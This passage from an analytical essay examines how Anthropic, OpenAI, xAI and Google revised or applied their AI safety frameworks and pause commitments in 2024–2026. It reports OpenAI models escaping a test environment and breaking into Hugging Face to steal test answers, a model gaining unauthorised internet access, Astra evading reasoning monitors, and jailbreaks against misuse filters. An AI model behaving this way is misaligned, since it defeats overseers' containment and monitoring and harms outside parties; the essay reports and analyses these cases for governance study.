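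Anthropic protected its promise by limiting when its exception applied, while METR relied on its exception being burdensome to invoke. But METR assumed that a developer would know when its scaling had stopped being safe, and determining this later proved to be the main difficulty.

### Arguments replace tests in 2024

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic widened its exception into a competitor clause. According to Williams and Freund, the clause applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary from his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the company would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its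 own models.

The new clause kept part of METR's admission but softened it, since a company can more easily say that AI in general has become risky than that its own work is no longer safe. The circumstances were also much more likely to arise, because competitors with strong models and weaker safeguards are normal in the industry, while a rogue actor on the brink of causing a catastrophe may never appear.

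The same revision changed how Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Staff had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the threshold, rather than run tests that the board had approved in advance. Anthropic explained that preset tests can miss new risks or trigger a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

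An affirmative case can be stricter or looser than a preset test. Suppose a test sets the danger threshold at 50 percent. A model that scores 48 passes, but staff making an affirmative case would have to explain why 48 is far enough below the danger level. If the model scores 52, it fails the test, but staff could argue in an affirmative case that the tasks were unrealistically easy. The company now has the burden of proof, which favours caution, but it also judges whether it has met that burden.

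Anthropic dropped other precise requirements at the same time, including the sixfold safety margin and a rule that testers use 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's best performance. It extended the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six. A model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation.

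Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some autonomy tests without the policy update that the text arguably required. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking. The three-month limit had rushed its testers, but the three-day delay counted as a lapse only because the policy set a fixed limit. It would not have clearly broken a promise to test "at appropriate intervals".

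### Revisions before the ASL-3 upgrade

Anthropic made two more changes in spring 2025, shortly before it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards. In version 2.1, dated 31 March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

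In version 2.2, from 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The ASL-3 safeguards took effect later that month.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the biological threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. This is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions, than through theft, and few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic made the change because it had realised the protection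 was unnecessary or because it could not provide the protection in time.

Staff who had to carry out the standard had also disagreed about what it required, because its wording was too loose. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and led the rewrite that became version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that some people thought ASL-3 security should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others were aiming lower. He considers the first goal unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably meets the lower one even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

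ASL-3 is nevertheless one of the old policy's clearest successes. Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution, and Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The affirmative case therefore worked as intended, although the safeguards were ready and the decision did not require a pause.

The threshold for automated AI research was harder to apply. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but conceded that ruling it out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk anyway. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold in version 3.0.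 Williams and Freund note that the replacement is set at what used to be the next level up. Anthropic no longer promises the detailed explanation, although its new reports may include some of the same information.

### Anthropic drops the pause commitment

Anthropic still opened version 2.2 by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

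Anthropic gave the collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

But Anthropic already had a clause that might have let it continue if a rival approached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The rewritten policy also lets it continue in other cases. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now willing to be the first to reach a dangerous threshold, even if its own model then adds a great deal to the risk.

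Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry recommendations include much stronger security (RAND's fourth level) to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic will campaign for these recommendations but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that "are not hard commitments" and publicly grades its progress toward them.

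Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. The company may conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry but continue partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk. It must then compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The policy therefore keeps part of METR's open admission but drops the pause.

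The reports need an outside reviewer only if they cover a model above the highest threshold and omit so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is above that threshold. Mowshowitz also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who worries that without fixed thresholds, danger may grow gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### Promises that depend on rivals' safeguards

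Anthropic moved its remaining promises to delay into an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard it could adopt at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

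Anthropic may end a delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and pausing helps its rivals catch up. A company six months ahead might therefore pause for less than six months, even if its safeguards were unfinished.

The promise to match careful rivals requires evidence about all of them. Suppose that Anthropic has four competitors, all careful, and an independent 50 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each. It will have the evidence it needs only about 6 percent of the time. Otherwise it has no duty to delay, even though all four rivals are careful. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether these promises apply.

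Karnofsky says this part of the policy is meant to signal intentions and does not robustly solve the coordination problem. He opposes reversing the burden of proof so that Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its rivals were being careful. The company might then have to stop, at great cost, when nobody thought stopping was a good idea.

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024. A model that could help experts create a new biological weapon would not count unless it could also speed up research this much.

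Anthropic has since redefined the term twice. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it explained that it meant the overall rate of progress in AI, not the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Under version 3.4, from July, a model also counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

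Version 3.4 also settled how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools bring it back to normal. Although the tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed on this basis, because overall progress is not accelerating. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

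Other revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. It called this addition a clarification. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, however, the company promised to share its complete reports with at least 200 employees, not with all staff who had regular clearance, as it had previously promised.

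Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons more precise. Instead of a model that could "significantly help" a capable team, it describes one that could substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is now a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so rivals' releases cannot shift it. OpenAI's biology threshold also has a fixed baseline.

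### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky mainly argues that the old promise was badly designed. He writes that he never regarded a voluntary pause as a core goal of such policies. In 2024 he gave two purposes for them, preparing safeguards in time and trying out future rules, and he also wanted them to build agreement about the risks. He thinks a promise can do this without being ironclad, because companies work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public goal.

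Karnofsky's best evidence is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. Stopping people from using its models to develop weapons took much more than inventing filters. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap and up to date. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners that offered the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the policy, which made the goal common knowledge and gave one officer a role in decisions across the company. He is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort.

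Outsiders dispute how much the safeguards achieved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated in a comment on Karnofsky's post that about ten hours of work could defeat the safeguards of basically any model. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 safeguards did not cover, and he accepted that he might be wrong. A commenter whose team had found a way around the biology filters put the work at about 40 hours and said the flaw had since been fixed. A determined group could still spend 40 hours on an attack, but it would have to find a new flaw.

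The later safety levels did not create the same urgency. People generally took them to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky says he would likewise run a five-kilometre race faster if he were trying to beat his own record rather than the world record.

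These goals also put pressure on the threshold findings. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but the pressure he describes matches the theoretical example's incentive to shade findings.

One critic replied that such pressure gave reason to doubt that Anthropic could govern itself, and that removing the pause commitment would free it to release very unsafe models. Karnofsky answered that feeling pressure is not a failure of governance. Both arguments could be right, since the change could make Anthropic's reports more honest and its releases more dangerous.

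Karnofsky also argues that a pause could come too early to persuade anyone else. The METR proposal, which he helped develop, assumed that a company would cross a single line and then sound the alarm. He now expects developers to spend a long time in a "grey zone", much like Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", where they can prove neither that their AI is safe nor that it is dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone there would look alarmist, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He believes a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, some of which he has listed privately, but he doubts he could define them well enough for a binding promise.

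He also opposed keeping the old text until Anthropic needed its exception. He expected that nobody would be alarmed when the company invoked the exception, and that other developers would conclude they could drop such promises once keeping them became inconvenient.

### What the critics say Anthropic broke

Habryka and Mowshowitz object that Anthropic let people rely on a promise it was not going to keep. They do not argue that Anthropic should pause simply because it had promised to. Mowshowitz quotes Habryka as calling the old policy "obviously unworkable", and thinks it is better to abandon a promise openly than to break it silently later.

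Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says that he was describing what the conditions were, not claiming that they would never change.

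In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka compared this defence to a website that tells a user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Mowshowitz reports that a prediction market on the question now puts the chance close to zero.

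Drake Thomas, another employee, accepted much of the criticism. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that the first version and many employees had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be. Thomas said this "reflected pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those at fault.

It is harder to establish who relied on the promise and what they lost. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but said its purpose was to make such commitments easier to write into law.

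Habryka says that when he warned people who wanted to stay ahead of China that China would steal the most powerful models, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft. Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in the claims that people relied on such commitments, but says he has seen few details of who promised what and who made plans because of it.

The critics also expect people to trust later promises less. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to say it is "intending" to do something instead of "committed" to it. He objects to Karnofsky treating the angry reaction as a further reason to avoid hard commitments, because the prospect of public anger was what enforced them.

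In the developer example, a binding promise that outsiders fully believed brought 8 units and was worth 5.5 to a developer that would lose 5 by pausing. If outsiders gave a new promise only half as much credit, it would bring 4 units and be worth only 1.5, even if the developer was certain to keep it. A company that has lost trust therefore has less reason to make another binding promise.

### Williams and Freund's mixed verdict

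Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the old exception had already made every commitment "conditional in principle", because Anthropic could lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. In their view, the new policy makes this condition more prominent and also reverses the default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might lower if its rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic is therefore no longer bound to the stronger safeguards when it is unsure what its rivals will do.

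They say that if its safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the pledge and used its exception. Using the exception would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. They think Anthropic did better to drop the pledge, explain why and add new reports. But they think it could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it released its most capable models.

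Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its reports. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to push harder for regulation. The loss of the pledge troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If that doubt was justified, the change reduced public safety less, but the critics also have a stronger case that staff should not have described the pledge as binding.

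### Loose wording or a promise too strict to keep

Anthropic's old pause commitment seems to have constrained the company to some extent, even though the policy had a competitor clause and executives judged the arguments about whether a model had reached a threshold. If the wording had let Anthropic do as it liked, the company would have had little reason to change it, but it spent about a year preparing a new version and accepted a good deal of public criticism. The pressure that Karnofsky describes also suggests that staff thought a pause was a real possibility. Anthropic therefore seems to have retreated because it did not want to meet the demands it expected.

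But those demands were vague. Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, and staff relied on a general understanding that the safeguards would have to keep out state-backed hackers. Thomas says that the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". Because Anthropic attached a strict consequence to a vague requirement, people could believe in the pledge for more than two years without learning whether the company could keep it. A precise standard might have shown the company much earlier that it could not meet its own requirements, giving it time to choose a standard that was difficult but possible.

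The power to amend the policy then allowed Anthropic to remove the pledge before it had to choose. Karnofsky rejects the idea that the company can revise its promises at any time, noting that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. But the public had no notice, because Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. If Anthropic had announced the proposal in February 2025 with twelve months' notice, the change could still have taken effect in February 2026. Recruits, investors and legislators would have known a year earlier not to count on the pause.

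The burden of the required response seems to have mattered more than the precision of the wording. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards even though the evidence was uncertain and its own staff read the standard in different ways, but it withdrew the promise to pause, which might have stopped its work for years. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 standard just before it took effect, and because no finding that a model had crossed a threshold ever forced the company to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge.

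Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Karnofsky is defending a policy he led and has a financial interest in Anthropic, while Habryka had long predicted that Anthropic's security promises would fail. Their accounts are most convincing when they admit something inconvenient, as Karnofsky does when he acknowledges the pressure on threshold findings. The internal discussions that might settle the question are mostly private.

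Anthropic's experience shows that a prominent pledge and many sincere employees are not enough to bind a company that can amend its own promise. It does not show whether the pledge would have survived if an independent body had controlled amendments, or whether looser frameworks hold up better. People noticed when Anthropic withdrew its promise because the promise was clear. If xAI writes that it "may" shut a system down and then decides not to, it has broken no promise, so a count of broken promises would make the vaguest frameworks look the most reliable.

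## What developers did when thresholds or incidents called for a pause

Anthropic promised to pause but withdrew the promise before it had to keep or break it. OpenAI retained its promise to halt development at its highest threshold, which one of its models, Astra, reached in 2026. Both companies also delayed training or releases when their frameworks did not clearly require them to.

| Episode | What the framework required | Who decided | Delay |
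|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A case that the model was far enough from the threshold | Chief executive | Nearly a week |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed | OpenAI's leadership | None known |
| OpenAI's training after the Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | A review of safeguards | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | A halt until OpenAI had specified stricter standards | OpenAI | Parts of the work, for several weeks |
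| OpenAI's most powerful models, September 2026 | A review of safeguards | OpenAI | A further delay to training |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No delay that Anthropic cited | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

### A release under disputed wording

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, the model passed the preset mark on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied safeguards as a precaution.

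At this level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to secure the model against theft and stop customers from misusing it. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acts deceptively or sabotages OpenAI's work.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected the claim and was confident it had complied with SB 53, the California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

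OpenAI's defence rests on a note in the system card that calls the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI wrote that the framework could give the impression that any model with High cyber capability needs these safeguards before wide internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It said it would clarify this in future versions.

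The framework gives this reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the column that describes the risk, while the next column lists the required safeguards without that condition. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" as a claim OpenAI can make when arguing that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have used the model's weak autonomy as part of its safety argument, not as a reason to skip the requirement.

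OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not tell whether the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy either, but concluded from substitute tests and expert judgment that the model lacked that capability. The system card includes some evidence against that conclusion. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours on difficult cyber tasks. Searching for bugs for that long is not the same as running an attack without human direction, but it makes the absence of long-range autonomy less obvious.

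OpenAI had some protection in place, having monitored internal use of its coding models for five months. But this monitoring happened only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. Strictly, the disputed requirement applied to OpenAI's own use of the model. Obeying it might have slowed the company's engineers without delaying the release to customers.

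Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. The group's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the language clear. No independent body could settle the matter before the release. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

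The safeguards against misuse attracted less attention but left OpenAI just as much room for judgment, because the framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the system that blocks dangerous answers and found six complete universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the testers' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release, partly because it expected its monitoring to catch people who used such methods. That decision may have been right, but the framework doesn't specify how many jailbreaks or hours of effort would have required OpenAI to wait.

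More precise wording didn't prevent a similar dispute at xAI. Gallagher reports that the company's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI had kept the power to decide which models the limit covered, and it said this one was exempt because it was for coding.

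Google and the Midas Project disagreed over when Google should repeat its risk evaluations. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, the company updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those for the older model, and later said that it had run additional ones. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher infers from this that customers had been using an unannounced new model during that week. Google had not confirmed this, and the Midas Project is a party to all three disputes.

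### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week and later deactivated the unreleased model.

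Critics asked whether the models had already reached Critical, the highest threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

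Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several specialists who thought the breach met this definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but noted that the exploits might not have covered "all severity levels". His doubt affects only the first condition. OpenAI could have denied the second by arguing that the strategy was not new or that Hugging Face was not a hardened target. It did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given the unreleased model that designation either.

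The breach also revived the February dispute. Johnston said that OpenAI had excused GPT-5.3-Codex from the misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, but that a model that had worked on its own for days clearly had that autonomy. Earlier compliance might not have prevented the breach, which involved other models and happened during a test, but the breach did happen inside the company, where those safeguards apply.

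OpenAI's response went well beyond what its framework required. If there is evidence that safeguards are not working, the framework's main text commits the company only to checking that evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI says it immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then allowed the work to resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

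OpenAI wrote that this came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An unclear result is therefore a reason to stop, but OpenAI has not adopted this default for its threshold findings. The default is much easier to adopt for a single task than for a whole model, because stopping one task by mistake may waste only a few hours.

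### What happened at the Critical threshold

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical need additional safeguards, but the halt applies only once a model reaches the threshold.

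OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, which it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra complied and was going ahead, while many other tasks were still on hold.

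On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it formally designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the designation and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. The company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after first saying it could not rule out Critical capability. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

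Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If the list of controls from 7 August was enough, the halt could have ended almost immediately. If the standard had to be a document that outsiders could compare with the company's actions, OpenAI was much further from having one. On 18 August it had not yet made its planned revision of the framework, and on 1 September it was still using the April 2025 threshold wording. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

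OpenAI decided that its safeguards were good enough before it made its threshold finding, so the finding did not stop anything. A company that wanted to avoid the halt clause could likewise delay its finding until it was ready to release the model. But OpenAI had good reasons to collect more evidence first, and it tightened its controls without waiting for that evidence. It also disclosed its suspicion within a day.

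The evidence for the safeguards was substantial but mixed. Without its outer layers of protection, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the kind of test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, giving each model the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

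But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its caveats to say that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting. The framework does not specify how much risk may remain, so these results cannot show whether OpenAI met its own standard.

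In the system card, OpenAI also applied the disputed misalignment requirement, saying that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capability "and ability to act autonomously". This is consistent with the reading OpenAI gave in February. By the time of the system card, the company needed the safeguards under either reading.

Later that month, OpenAI delayed training again. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay applied to its most powerful models and came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI had paused to improve containment, resumed, and had another containment failure within weeks. The second failure shows that OpenAI's judgment in August that it was safe to resume was weak evidence of safety. It does not prove that the first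 pause was too short, since some flaws appear only when models are running.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had held back a model well before these events. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg report, safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei in February 2025 that the soon-to-launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. Staff tested the model for nearly a week, a delay Amodei called painful, and concluded that it was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic then released it.

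Discretion only partly explains that delay. The version of the policy then in force required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from the threshold, and the warning had put that case in doubt. Amodei might have made the same choice without a policy, but the policy gave the people who raised the alarm a requirement they could cite.

A much longer delay came in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, cites an October post by Amodei about a model called Mythos. He wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the company accepted a large commercial loss just as it was removing the promise to pause from its policy. Amodei estimated the loss himself and published the estimate months later.

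On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, no incident or specific security concern prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

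Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. METR, which Anthropic had invited to study its internal data, estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress as three months did the year before. Rivals did not stop. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

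Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from the announcement, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The commentary accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already told prospective investors in October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement to them could have had legal consequences. But Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not hold up the products that were bringing in revenue.

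Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also set out five principles for AI legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. The law would also slow development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match.

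This is an if-then commitment in the form of a law. Because it would cover every developer in the country, it would largely remove Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least among US companies. It would also deal with time inconsistency, since a developer could not rewrite the law when a threshold came close.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as a matching improvement under the law, and that phrase is as vague as "appropriate safeguards". But a regulator, unlike a developer, would at least have no product to launch. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI company Argil quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials who could shut AI down. He also objects that large companies would end up writing rules that keep smaller ones out. The first objection is an argument for courts and appeals. The second is weaker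 if the thresholds cover only the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build.

In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz supports much of the proposal but doubts that it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy SB 53, and he expects that developers could satisfy a duty to assess risks in a similar way. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, but he says that neither has given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

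Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. If a company trained such a model every 120 days, the proposed law would keep each new model out of that research for half to three quarters of the cycle, and Anthropic's rule would do so for about an eighth. A rule based on dates is easier to check than one based on capability, but the company still decides which research counts as safety work.

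Amodei considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks how Amodei would find this out, and the promise includes no test for deciding that.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay later the same day. According to Lotz's summary, they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei's law would allow a more capable model once its safeguards matched its capabilities, whereas a limit on intelligence could block the model even then.

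### Whether these pauses make binding promises unnecessary

Developers slowed down in 2025 and 2026 despite heavy competition, mostly without a clause that forced them to. OpenAI's framework required only a review after the Hugging Face breach, but the company paused training for two weeks. Anthropic delayed its next model even though it had already removed its promise to pause. A strict framework that listed only capability thresholds would have required neither delay. These cases are good evidence that executives with discretion sometimes use it to be more careful than their frameworks require.

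These pauses are much weaker evidence that a promise is unnecessary. In the earlier example, reputation alone led a developer to accept a small loss from pausing but not a large one. We would therefore expect short pauses from a company with no binding commitment. A public incident increases the loss from carrying on, so the same developer might accept a larger loss from pausing until public attention moved on. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed containment failures, and its partial pause on Astra came while the company was still under scrutiny for the first failure.

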